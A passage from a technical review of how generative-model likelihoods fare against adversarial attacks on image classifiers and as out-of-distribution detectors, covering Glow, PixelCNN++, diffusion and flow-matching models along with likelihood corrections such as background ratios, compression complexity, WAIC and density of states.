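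The result depended on how Schott and colleagues measured the change to the image. When the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3, their model's accuracy fell to 8%, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network. Rounding pixels to black or white raised their model's accuracy to 77%, but rounding suits MNIST in particular, because nearly all its pixels are already black or white. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of ordinary test images correctly.

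### What the attacker knows

Most of these tests used attackers who knew less than a real attacker might. Song and colleagues gave attackers the classifier's weights but mostly tested attacks aimed at the classifier alone. In the main experiments by Li and colleagues, attackers also had full access to the classifier but did not know that a detector existed. Such tests show whether existing attacks leave unusual traces, but not whether an attacker could avoid leaving them by trying to.

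Researchers therefore test defences with adaptive attacks, which target the defence as well as the classifier. In the strictest version, white-box testing, the attacker knows the design and weights of the whole system, including any detector. A weaker attacker might know the training data and see the class probabilities, or might only be able to submit images and see the labels.

Song and colleagues thought an attack on their whole system would be difficult. Their own attempt took about ten hours for 100 images and failed. They also reasoned that a change that raises the likelihood is unlikely to also fool a separately trained classifier. But *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported an attack on the whole system that reduced its accuracy to 9%, with changes of about 8 levels. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra protection.

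Li and colleagues had also tried attacking the classifier and detector together, and concluded that the attack could not defeat both. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined this defence and twelve others from leading conferences. Its attacks lowered the classifier's accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, an attack that accounted for the detector succeeded every time. On MNIST, each attacked image succeeded about 90% of the time because the classifier's answers were partly random. Fixing the randomness raised this to 100%.

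This is limited evidence against likelihood, because the detector that Tramèr and colleagues defeated was based on class probabilities. That detector had performed best. They also found that the terms describing the image hardly differed between classes, so the classifier's decision depended almost entirely on a separate network that predicted the label. They left open whether similar attacks would work on the model by Schott and colleagues.

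Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they studied, though nearly all had been published with some adaptive evaluation. A test by a defence's own designers is therefore limited evidence that the defence works, even if the test takes account of the detector.

### A nearly exact model that an attacker can still fool

Poor density models could explain failures like these, but Fetaya and colleagues constructed an example in which even a nearly exact model is not safe. In an earlier example by Gilmer and colleagues, with classes on spheres, an attack need not change the true density of an input. A generative model could still detect such an attack by assigning the input low likelihood under every class. The classes in that example also don't overlap, so any imperfect classifier built from a joint density has an infinite KL divergence in one direction.

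Let U(a, b) be the uniform distribution over points whose distance from the origin lies between a and b, in d dimensions. Two equally common classes have the densities

$$p(x\mid 0) = \lambda_1 U(0,1) + (1-\lambda_1)\,U(1,1+\Delta)$$

$$p(x\mid 1) = \lambda_2 U(0,1) + (1-\lambda_2)\,U(2,3)$$

Class 0 lies mostly in a thin shell just outside the unit ball, and class 1 mostly in a shell much further out. Both classes also have a little mass inside the ball. The model q is exact for class 1 but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and thin shell together, so that q(x|0) = U(0, 1 + Δ).

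Take d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, with Δ = 0.01, λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 0.000001. The ball of radius 1.01 has V = 1.01³⁰⁷² ≈ 1.9 × 10¹³ times the volume of the unit ball. Almost all the volume is therefore in the thin shell, and the model's even spread puts almost none of class 0 inside the unit ball, where 0.1% of that class belongs. This hardly affects the divergence from data to model:

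$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\lambda_1\log(\lambda_1 V) + (1-\lambda_1)\log\frac{(1-\lambda_1)V}{V-1}\Big] \approx 0.011 \text{ nats}$$

In the other direction, KL(q||p) is about 0.0005 nats. The model also classifies 99.95% of the data correctly, since it misclassifies only the class 0 points inside the unit ball.

Those few errors are within reach of nearly half the data. Anyone can move a class 0 point from the thin shell into the unit ball by shifting it at most 0.01 towards the origin, whereas two random points in the shell are about 1.4 apart. The shell holds 49.95% of all the data. Once a point is inside the ball, three things are true of it:

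- It still belongs to class 0, with a true probability of λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂), or 99.9%.
- The model gives class 0 a probability of 1/(1 + λ₂V), or about 5 in 100 million, and so is almost certain that the point belongs to class 1.
- Its density under the model has risen by a factor of 1 + λ₂V, or about 19 million, so a detector that flags low likelihood is less likely to flag it than before.

The attack also raises the points' true density, so it doesn't push them off the manifold either. An exact model would accept them too, but would classify them correctly.

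Fetaya and colleagues prove that a model can fit the data arbitrarily well, by KL divergence in both directions, and still make confident mistakes that likelihood doesn't expose. For any limits on the two divergences and the attacker's step, and any required confidence in the mistakes, there is a case in some high enough dimension where an attacker can cause such mistakes on more than a third of the data. A good fit in either direction of KL divergence therefore can't guarantee that likelihood will detect adversarial examples.

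The proof does not show that photographs have this geometry. Fetaya and colleagues say that the construction depends on the shape of the data, not on how the model learns, and they leave open whether models or data are at fault in practice. The construction also defeats only detectors that look for low likelihood. Only 0.05% of ordinary points lie inside the unit ball, so a detector could reject everything there as unusually likely and raise very few false alarms. This would be much harder on real images, because the log-likelihood rises by about 24 bits in the example, while the log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 photographs differ by more than a thousand.

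### Attacks on a working detector

Fetaya and colleagues also attacked their own versions of Glow, which rejected any image whose likelihood fell below a threshold. They used two standard attacks: the Carlini–Wagner attack, which requires access to the model's internals, and the boundary attack, which requires only its decisions. They ran each attack against the classifier alone and against the classifier combined with the likelihood threshold.

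The table shows how often an attack fooled the classifier without being flagged. Each cell gives the results for two models, one trained with the loss that favours classification and the other with class information in a small part of the noise vector.

| Dataset | Attack | Aimed at classifier only | Aimed at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 0%, 1% | 17%, 14% |
| MNIST | Boundary | 43%, 36% | 0%, 0% |
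| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 0%, 0% | 6%, 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 67%, 72% | 100%, 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack always succeeded once it took account of the detector, even though the detector was strict enough to reject more than a fifth of genuine test photographs. The changes were tiny, with a Euclidean length of at most 33 levels over the whole image, or about 0.6 levels per colour value if spread evenly.

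Testing with only the Carlini–Wagner attack would have led to the opposite conclusion, because it succeeded in at most 6% of cases on CIFAR-10, even when it targeted the detector. Li and colleagues found similar robustness on their two CIFAR-10 classes, but Fetaya and colleagues point out that Li's group had not tried the boundary attack.

The 0% for MNIST is also misleading on its own. The boundary attack probably failed there because it had to pass through blends of two digits, which the detector flags. But an attacker can ignore the detector, and the version of the attack that did so got past it 36% to 43% of the time.

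### Changing the likelihood itself

An attacker may also want to change an image's likelihood without fooling any classifier. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, showed that small changes can make an ordinary photograph look like an outlier to Glow, or random noise look normal. In one case, changing a noise image by up to 8 levels improved its score from 11 to 4.2 bits per dimension, within the range of genuine photographs. They warn that similar attacks on a system that screens medical images for anomalies could lead to false diagnoses.

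The table shows the average bits per dimension of CIFAR-10 test images after attacks that lower the likelihood. The columns give the largest change to any colour value.

| Model | No change | 1 level | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Glow | 3.4 | 6.3 | 14 | 320 | 2,000,000 |
| Glow trained on attacked images | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Glow trained on both kinds | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

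Changing each value by at most one level costs an image about 8,900 bits of log-likelihood under the ordinary Glow. That is nearly three times the average gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. (Scores for changes of 8 levels or more varied between evaluations, so the last figure in that row is only a rough one.)

A Gaussian model shows where the sensitivity comes from. Starting from the mean, a change of length ε lowers the log-density by ε²/(2λ), where λ is the variance of the data in that direction. The log-density therefore falls most along the direction in which the data vary least. In the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the difference between the pixels has very little variance. A change of length 0.5 that moves the pixels apart lowers the log-density by 12.5 nats, while a change of the same length that brightens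 both equally lowers it by about 0.06 nats. Images contain thousands of neighbouring pixels that are almost equal, so a faint pattern of differences can lower the log-density a great deal.

Pope and colleagues also applied adversarial training to the density model itself. In the simplest Gaussian case, with equal variance in every direction, this training leaves the mean unchanged and increases the variance. The flatter density is less sensitive to small changes in the input, but it fits ordinary data less well. Under a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the worst change of length 1 lowers the log-likelihood of a typical sample by about 56 nats. Doubling the variance halves that drop to 28 nats, but it lowers the average log-likelihood of unaltered samples by about 297 nats.

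For Glow, training on equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images worked much better than that calculation suggests. The score on ordinary photographs worsened only from 3.4 to 3.6, and the enormous losses disappeared. But the likelihood was still easy to manipulate. A change of one level worsened the score from 3.6 to 4.7, or by about 3,400 bits, enough to push many ordinary photographs below any useful threshold.

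### Likelihoods from diffusion models

Diffusion models have given likelihood-based classification its best results against attackers, although as a way to choose the right label rather than to detect attacks. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) proposed that an accurate density over the whole input space should lead to more reliable class probabilities. Like other diffusion classifiers, it scores each label y by how well the model predicts the noise ε added to an image x, here averaged over many noise levels t:

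$$L_y = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,t}\big[w_t\,\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\varepsilon\rVert^2\big], \qquad p(y\mid x) \approx \frac{e^{-L_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{-L_{y'}}}$$

Here w_t is the weight for each noise level. Up to a constant, −L_y is a lower bound on log p(x|y), so if all labels are equally common, the formula is Bayes' rule with this bound in place of log p(x|y). If the gap between the bound and log p(x|y) is the same for every label, it cancels.

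As with earlier defences, good results against known attacks didn't show that other attacks would fail. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for guarantees that hold against every attack below a given size. They proved that the class probabilities can change only gradually as the image changes, because the probabilities are computed by averaging over added noise. This limit doesn't get worse as the number of dimensions grows. On its own, though, it guarantees little, because the certified changes had an average length of 0.156 and could never exceed 0.39.

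To get a stronger guarantee, they used randomised smoothing. This method classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. A small change to the image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning class gets at least a share p_A of the votes, and every other class gets at most p_B, then no change shorter than

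$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the answer, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 99% and 1%, R is about 0.58. Since every copy is noisy, Chen and colleagues had to derive new bounds on the likelihood of noisy images under each label.

Their classifier got 91.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right. It was provably correct against any change up to length 0.25 for 82.2% of images, up to 0.5 for 70.7%, and up to 0.75 for 54.5%. The smallest of these lengths is almost twice the limit under which the boundary attack always succeeded against the Glow detector. (The shares come from a finite number of noisy copies, so each guarantee holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty.)

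The guarantee covers the label but not a detector that thresholds the likelihood. Comparing labels for the same image cancels most of what its pixels contribute to the likelihood, but a threshold on p(x) is affected by all of it. A diffusion model is also not enough by itself, since Zimmermann and colleagues used one without smoothing and it remained vulnerable.

Recent defences often use diffusion models without computing a likelihood. One approach, the successor to PixelDefend, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove the attacker's change as well. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an evaluation that found researchers had overestimated how much this helps. Such systems are difficult to test because they involve randomness and heavy computation.

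The same idea can also provide a robustness guarantee. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes a system that adds Gaussian noise to the input, removes it with a diffusion model and gives the result to an ordinary classifier, so that randomised smoothing can provide the guarantee. The denoised images differ somewhat from the classifier's training images, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports higher certified accuracy after training on the most difficult of these differences. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) is closer to generative classification, because it applies Bayes' rule to a mixture of Gaussians, though over a pretrained network's features instead of pixels.

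*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that the leading classifiers on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, still depend on adversarial training. It uses diffusion models to provide extra training images and features for the classifier to match, and using both improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Using diffusion features alone takes less compute. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) found that small classifiers trained on these features resist some attacks without full adversarial training, but less well than the best adversarially trained networks.

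## Can likelihood be corrected to detect outliers?

Likelihood fails as an outlier detector in a fairly predictable way, by favouring simple images. Apart from the typicality test and the thresholds on intrinsic dimension, several research groups have therefore tried to correct the likelihood. If we knew the density q of the outliers, the ratio q/p would be the best possible score, so it is useful to ask what each correction assumes about q.

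### Dividing out the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, traced the inversion on FashionMNIST to empty background. Under their PixelCNN++, the log-likelihood of an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels, and pictures of handwritten digits are mostly black. They suppose that an image has a background part x_B and a meaningful part x_S, independent of each other, so that p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S). A second model p₀, the background model, should capture only the background. The score is

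$$\log p(x) - \log p_0(x) \approx \log p(x_S) - \log p_0(x_S)$$

and a low value marks an outlier. The background cancels only if both models predict it equally well.

The background model has the same architecture as the main one and is trained on the same images, but with 10% to 30% of the pixel values replaced at random. The noise is meant to destroy the objects but preserve the general statistics of the background. Ren and colleagues sometimes also penalise large weights in the network. The method needs about twice as much computation as a single model.

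For PixelCNN++, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Ren and colleagues had chosen the background model's noise level and weight penalty using other outliers, which were NotMNIST letters for the first comparison and greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs for the second. When they chose these settings without real outliers, using clothing images with 2% of the pixels randomised, the AUROC against MNIST digits was still 0.958. But in the run they report in detail, the same settings gave only 0.414 against NotMNIST letters, and no settings gave more than 0.798.

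Interpreting the score as a ratio q/p means assuming that outliers look like noisy versions of the training images, but the house numbers in SVHN do not. A classifier trained to tell clean images from noisy ones should in principle learn much the same ratio, but the one Ren and colleagues tested scored only 0.508 against SVHN. The method probably works less because of the noisy images themselves than because both density models assign too high a likelihood to smooth images, by a similar amount.

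### Unknown bacteria

Ren and colleagues developed the method to identify bacteria from fragments of DNA. They cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria nobody has described, so a classifier will often receive sequences from classes that were missing from its training data.

Their benchmark splits classes of bacteria by date of discovery. Ten classes known before 2011 are the normal data, 60 discovered between 2011 and 2016 are used to choose settings, and 60 discovered later are the test outliers. Each input is a DNA fragment of 250 letters, and the density model is an autoregressive network.

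On bacterial DNA fragments, likelihood detected new classes only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.626, though it was not inverted. It depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and is a poor indicator of whether a class is new. Dividing the likelihood by that of a background model largely removed this dependence and raised the AUROC to 0.755, compared with 0.697 for the best classifier-based method. The corrected score still misranks about one in four pairs of a fragment from a training class and a fragment from a new class. Bacteria that were genetically further from the training classes were easier to detect.

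### A background model of general images

Schirrmeister and colleagues trained the background model on Tiny, the large collection of web images, instead of on noisy copies of the training set, so the same background model can be used for many narrower sets of photographs. The table gives AUROCs for a Glow model's likelihood alone, and for that likelihood divided by the likelihood from a second Glow or a PixelCNN++, both trained on Tiny. LSUN is a set of scene photographs.

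| Trained on | Outliers | Glow alone | Divided by Glow | Divided by PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.103 | 0.874 | 0.183 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The likelihood ratio cancels only the biases that both models share. With a matching background model, it improves detection in every row of the table, including the one where likelihood alone already worked. With PixelCNN++ as the background model, it made detection of LSUN much worse. PixelCNN++ is a better density model than Glow, but its advantage is larger on CIFAR photographs than on house numbers, so dividing by its likelihood makes the CIFAR photographs look anomalous.

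The choice of background images also matters. On a set of brain scans, Schirrmeister and colleagues treated one type of magnetic resonance image as normal and three other types as outliers. Likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.533. Dividing it by the Tiny model's likelihood gave 0.683, and dividing it by the likelihood from a model trained on all four types of scan gave 0.783. The last model's training data included the outlier types, so it was much closer to the true q.

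### Training on known outliers

A collection of likely outliers can also go into the training of the main model. In their 2018 work on outlier exposure, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich trained a PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 while showing it images from Tiny as examples of what to reject, leaving out those that also appear in CIFAR. They used a margin loss, which in its usual form is

$$\max\big(0,\; m + \log p(x_{\text{out}}) - \log p(x_{\text{in}})\big)$$

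The loss is zero once the log-likelihood of the normal image x_in is at least m higher than that of the outlier x_out. AUROC rose from 0.158 to 0.758 against SVHN, and from 0.524 to 0.685 against CIFAR-100.

Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the fixed margin with a comparison to their general model, p_g:

$$L_{\text{out}} = -\lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p_g(x_{\text{out}}) - \log p(x_{\text{out}})}{T}\right)$$

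Here σ is the logistic function, λ sets the weight of the loss, and T sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The loss is small when the specialised model gives the outlier much less likelihood than the general model does. After Glow was trained with this loss, thresholding its likelihood detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.842 after training with the margin loss. Also using the ratio as the score raised the AUROC to 0.986.

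For CIFAR-100, the new loss raised the AUROC of plain likelihood from 0.517 to 0.849, on a pair of datasets that most other methods fail to separate. But CIFAR-100 is a labelled subset of Tiny, so the training outliers were unusually similar to the test outliers. Training on a narrower set of outliers can leave other outliers undetected. For example, the flow that Kirichenko and colleagues trained to reject CelebA still failed on house numbers.

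### Subtracting the compressed file size

An ordinary image compressor can replace the background model and needs no training. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* because simple images both compress well and get high likelihoods. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed file size was −0.90 or stronger across a dozen datasets.

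Their score subtracts the file size from the model's bits per dimension:

$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D} - \frac{|C(x)|}{D}$$

|C(x)| is the length of the compressed file in bits, and a high S marks an outlier. A compressor that needs |C(x)| bits corresponds to a model that gives the image a probability of 2 to the power −|C(x)|, so this is another likelihood ratio. A model trained on photographs of animals should beat a general-purpose compressor by a wide margin on such photographs and by less on anything else.

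Suppose, with made-up but plausible numbers, that a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives an image of a house number 2.40 bits per dimension, or 7,373 bits in total. A compressor stores the image in 1,000 bytes, which is 8,000 bits or 2.60 per dimension, so S is 2.40 − 2.60 = −0.20. A photograph of a dog gets 3.50 bits per dimension from the model and compresses to 1,600 bytes, or 4.17 bits per dimension, so its S is −0.67. The model saves 2,048 bits on the dog compared with the compressor, but only 627 on the house number. The house number therefore has the higher S, and a detector would rightly rank it as more anomalous even though its likelihood is higher.

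A cruder compressor can undo this. If it compressed the house number to 1,400 bytes and the dog to 1,800, the scores would be −1.25 and −1.19, and the dog would look more anomalous.

Real compressors differ about as much. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, Serrà and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.083 with likelihood alone, 0.787 with PNG, 0.950 with the newer format FLIF and 0.974 with JPEG2000. For Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested against MNIST, JPEG2000 was no better than guessing (0.493), while FLIF reached 0.997. Someone would need examples of outliers to know which compressor to use.

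These figures are also somewhat inflated. Schirrmeister and colleagues point out that Serrà and colleagues used training images as the normal images, and a model usually fits those better than new ones. In Serrà and colleagues' own results with Glow, the score flagged CIFAR-10's test images as outliers with an AUROC of 0.618. When Schirrmeister and colleagues used unseen images as the normal ones, they got an AUROC of 0.754 against SVHN with PNG.

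They also found that the correction can make detection worse. For a Glow trained on SVHN, it lowered the AUROC against CIFAR-10 from 0.983 to 0.744. Subtracting the file size makes complicated images look more normal, which hurts detection when the outliers are more complicated than the training data. Over nine pairs of datasets, the average AUROC was 0.613 for Glow's likelihood alone, 0.730 with the PNG correction and 0.857 with the Tiny background model.

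*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applies the idea to diffusion models. It reports that complexity strongly affects the part of the likelihood bound from low noise levels, and that a ratio corrected for complexity performs about as well as the best other detectors based on generative models.

### Disagreement between models

Choi and colleagues tried a correction that uses no background model. They assume that models trained from different random starting weights agree about familiar images and disagree about unfamiliar ones. Their score, the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), subtracts the variance of the log-likelihood across the models from its mean:

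$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

A low value marks an outlier. With five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.075 to 1.000 against SVHN and from 0.756 to 0.997 against CelebA.

Because the variance is a squared quantity, a small disagreement between models can have a large effect. In the 2018 Glow experiments, the average log-likelihood was about 2,300 nats per image higher for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. If the models' log-likelihoods for each CIFAR-10 image were identical, a standard deviation of 48 nats (only about 0.02 bits per dimension) between their log-likelihoods for SVHN would cancel that difference. The variance would also weigh about 44% more relative to the mean if log-likelihood were measured in bits instead of nats.

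Choi and colleagues were puzzled that WAIC worked. In a Gaussian example, WAIC is highest at the centre, just like the likelihood, so it should not recognise outliers that are too close to the centre. They suggested that the likelihood of house-number images might be very sensitive to a model's starting weights and design.

WAIC may detect outliers only with some models. Ren and colleagues computed it with five PixelCNN++ models and got an AUROC of 0.146 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, hardly better than the likelihood alone. On bacterial sequences, WAIC scored 0.628 and the likelihood 0.626.

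### Likelihood regret

*Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) introduces an outlier score for variational autoencoders, in which an encoder maps an image to a distribution q over codes and a decoder turns codes back into images. For each test image, the method trains only the encoder for some extra steps to raise the lower bound on that image's log-likelihood. The regret is the increase in the bound, and a large regret marks an outlier.

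The bound equals log p(x) minus the KL divergence from q to the correct distribution of codes, p(z|x). The decoder stays fixed, so log p(x) is the same before and after and cancels:

$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q_{\text{before}}\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_{\text{after}}\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)$$

The regret therefore measures how badly the encoder handled the image rather than how likely the image is. In practice, Xiao and colleagues estimate the likelihood with a tighter bound, so the cancellation is only approximate. Using the regret to detect outliers relies on the assumption that the encoder makes larger errors on them.

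For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.193 to 0.875. Against CelebA it was 0.714, and against random noise 0.994. The decoder must stay fixed. When Xiao and colleagues let the extra training change it too, the AUROC against SVHN fell to 0.195, probably because the network could then adapt to any single image, familiar or not. The extra steps took less than 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as estimating the likelihood. The method does not apply directly to Glow and PixelCNN because they have no separate encoder to adjust.

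Xiao and colleagues also tried the earlier corrections on the same autoencoder. The ratio with a noise-trained background model scored 0.265 against SVHN, down from 0.930 with PixelCNN++. The PNG correction scored 0.912 against SVHN but 0.032 against random noise, which plain likelihood detects perfectly. The autoencoder averaged 4.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 5.98 on noise. Noise can't be compressed below about 8 bits per dimension, so its S is about 6 − 8 = −2. A photograph with the average CIFAR-10 likelihood therefore looks more anomalous than noise if PNG stores it in less than about 6.1 bits per dimension.

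### Density of states

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* observes that most of these corrections reduce an image to one or a few numbers derived from its overall likelihood. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) combines several such numbers and checks how common each one is among the training images. The name comes from physics, where the density of states is the number of configurations of a system that share a given value of some quantity.

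For a flow, the usual statistics T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the log-likelihood, the log-density of the noise vector and the volume term. The method computes each of them for n training images x_i and smooths the values into a density, by placing a narrow bell curve φ of width h_j on each value. The score of a new image adds up the log-densities:

$$\mathrm{DoSE}(x) = \sum_j \log\left[\frac{1}{n h_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi\!\left(\frac{T_j(x)-T_j(x_i)}{h_j}\right)\right]$$

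A low score marks an outlier. The method works with any trained model and needs neither outliers nor a second network. If the log-likelihood were its only statistic, the method would be close to a typicality test on a single image. The other two statistics, the noise density and the volume term, can reveal an image for which the first is unusually low and the second unusually high, even if their sum, the log-likelihood, looks ordinary.

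Adding the log-densities treats the statistics as independent, which they can't be for a flow, because the log-likelihood is exactly the sum of the other two. Morningstar and colleagues therefore also tested a version that models the statistics jointly with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data. Both versions can detect outliers only if the chosen statistics have unusual values or an unusual combination of values. Morningstar and colleagues reported better results than other unsupervised detectors on established hard benchmarks.

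### The corrections on flow-matching models

In 2026, Bomatter and colleagues retested three of the corrections on flow-matching models. They used PNG for the complexity correction and five models for WAIC. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Trained on | Outliers | Likelihood | Complexity | WAIC | Density of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.432 |
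| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.736 | 0.997 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.717 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.776 |
| Average | | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

On average, the complexity correction and WAIC detected outliers slightly worse than uncorrected likelihood. Both improved detection on the well-known pair of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but worsened it by at least as much on other dataset pairs.

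The complexity correction's 0.782 on that pair is almost the same as the 0.787 that Serrà and colleagues reported for Glow with PNG. But they had trained models only on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. For the model trained on CelebA, the correction made the inversion worse, lowering the AUROC against SVHN from 0.179 to 0.077. An AUROC that low means the model of faces usually saved more bits relative to PNG on a house number than on a face. A stronger compressor might have changed this, since FLIF did better than PNG against SVHN in the earlier tests.

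WAIC assumes that likelihoods vary more between models for outliers than for ordinary images. It failed because the five models' likelihoods did not consistently vary more for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that flow-matching models give much more stable likelihoods than Glow does. If they are right, WAIC depended on a weakness of older models, and better training removes the variation that WAIC uses. Training and evaluating the four additional models also took about 400 hours of computing, compared with about 100 for the main comparison between datasets.

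Density of states clearly did best, and it kept the high AUROCs of the models trained on SVHN. Like the typicality test, it did poorly where likelihoods overlap, with an AUROC of 0.432 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. On the artificially damaged photographs of CIFAR-10-C, its average AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.59 for likelihood, but it was close to chance on fog (0.49) and elastic distortion (0.53). In the pooled CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets, most of the 150 images it ranked as most anomalous were false alarms on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, many of them very simple.

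Bomatter and colleagues did not re-test likelihood regret, outlier exposure, or ratios with a trained background model. The ratio with a general-image model had the most consistent results on Glow, but only when both models were of the same kind. Using it with flow matching would probably require training a second flow-matching model on a broad collection of images that resembles the outliers more than the normal data does.

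## What can a generative model offer besides its likelihood?

The corrections above still use the likelihood, which discards most of what a model computes about an image. A flow-matching model turns the image into a vector of noise, and a diffusion model can try to restore the image from copies with different amounts of added noise. Several research groups have built outlier detectors from these outputs. The detectors often work far better than likelihood, although reconstruction error can favour simple images for much the same reason as likelihood does.

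### Testing the noise vector

Run backwards, an exact flow-matching model of CIFAR-10 would turn CIFAR-10 photographs into standard Gaussian noise, with 3,072 independent values per image. Bomatter and colleagues treat those values as 3,072 separate draws from a bell curve, which is enough for ordinary statistical tests on a single image. Their method is called Signal in the Noise:

1. Follow the model's differential equation back from the image to its noise vector z.
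2. Test whether the values of z follow a standard normal distribution.
3. Test whether the values are independent of each other.
4. Score the image by whichever test gives the more unusual result.

For the distribution, they use the Anderson–Darling statistic. It sorts the values from smallest, z₍₁₎, to largest, z₍D₎, and compares them with the cumulative normal distribution Φ:

$$S_{\text{AD}} = -D - \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln\Phi(z_{(i)}) + \ln\big(1-\Phi(z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big]$$

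A wrong mean, variance or shape raises it. The test for independence uses Fourier analysis to find the power of z at each frequency, then divides the standard deviation of these powers by their mean. This ratio is about 1 for independent noise, and patterns in z raise it. For example, a vector that alternates between 1 and −1 would pass a check of its length, but all its power is at one frequency, so its ratio is about 55.

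The two statistics have different scales, so Bomatter and colleagues convert each into the share of normal calibration images with a lower value and use the larger share as the image's score.

For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the noise test's AUROC was 0.946 against SVHN and 0.671 against CelebA. Its average over all six pairs of datasets was 0.92, compared with 0.78 for density of states, the best of the corrections tested. On artificially damaged CIFAR-10 photographs, the noise test averaged 0.85 and did worst on reduced contrast, at 0.60.

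### False alarms and plain backgrounds

A user who flags every score above 0.95 will wrongly flag more than 5% of normal images, because an image can exceed that level on either statistic. If the statistics were independent, the rate would be 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. Bomatter and colleagues therefore split the calibration images in half. They use one half to compute the two shares and the other to measure how often the larger share exceeds any given level in normal images.

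They prove a limit on the resulting false alarm rate, but it is loose for small calibration sets. With 5,000 calibration images and 95% confidence, the limit allows a true rate of about 20% when the nominal rate is 5%. On CIFAR-10 test images, the measured rates stayed close to the nominal ones. False alarms stay controlled even with a poor flow model, but the detector can miss more outliers. The same calibration would work for any score, including likelihood.

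The theory behind the test applies to sources of images, not to single images. If the model is exact, any source other than the training distribution produces noise vectors that are not Gaussian as a group, though each vector could still look ordinary. For example, a source that produced the same typical CIFAR-10 photograph every time would be very different from CIFAR-10, but its one noise vector would pass both tests.

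In practice, the model is also inexact on some normal images. Large areas of constant background remain visible in the noise vector, even for CIFAR-10 photographs, and the distribution test flags these images. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's design causes this. Still, when the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets were pooled, most of the 150 images with the highest scores on the distribution test were house numbers, whereas the 150 images picked out by likelihood were all false alarms.

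### Reconstruction error

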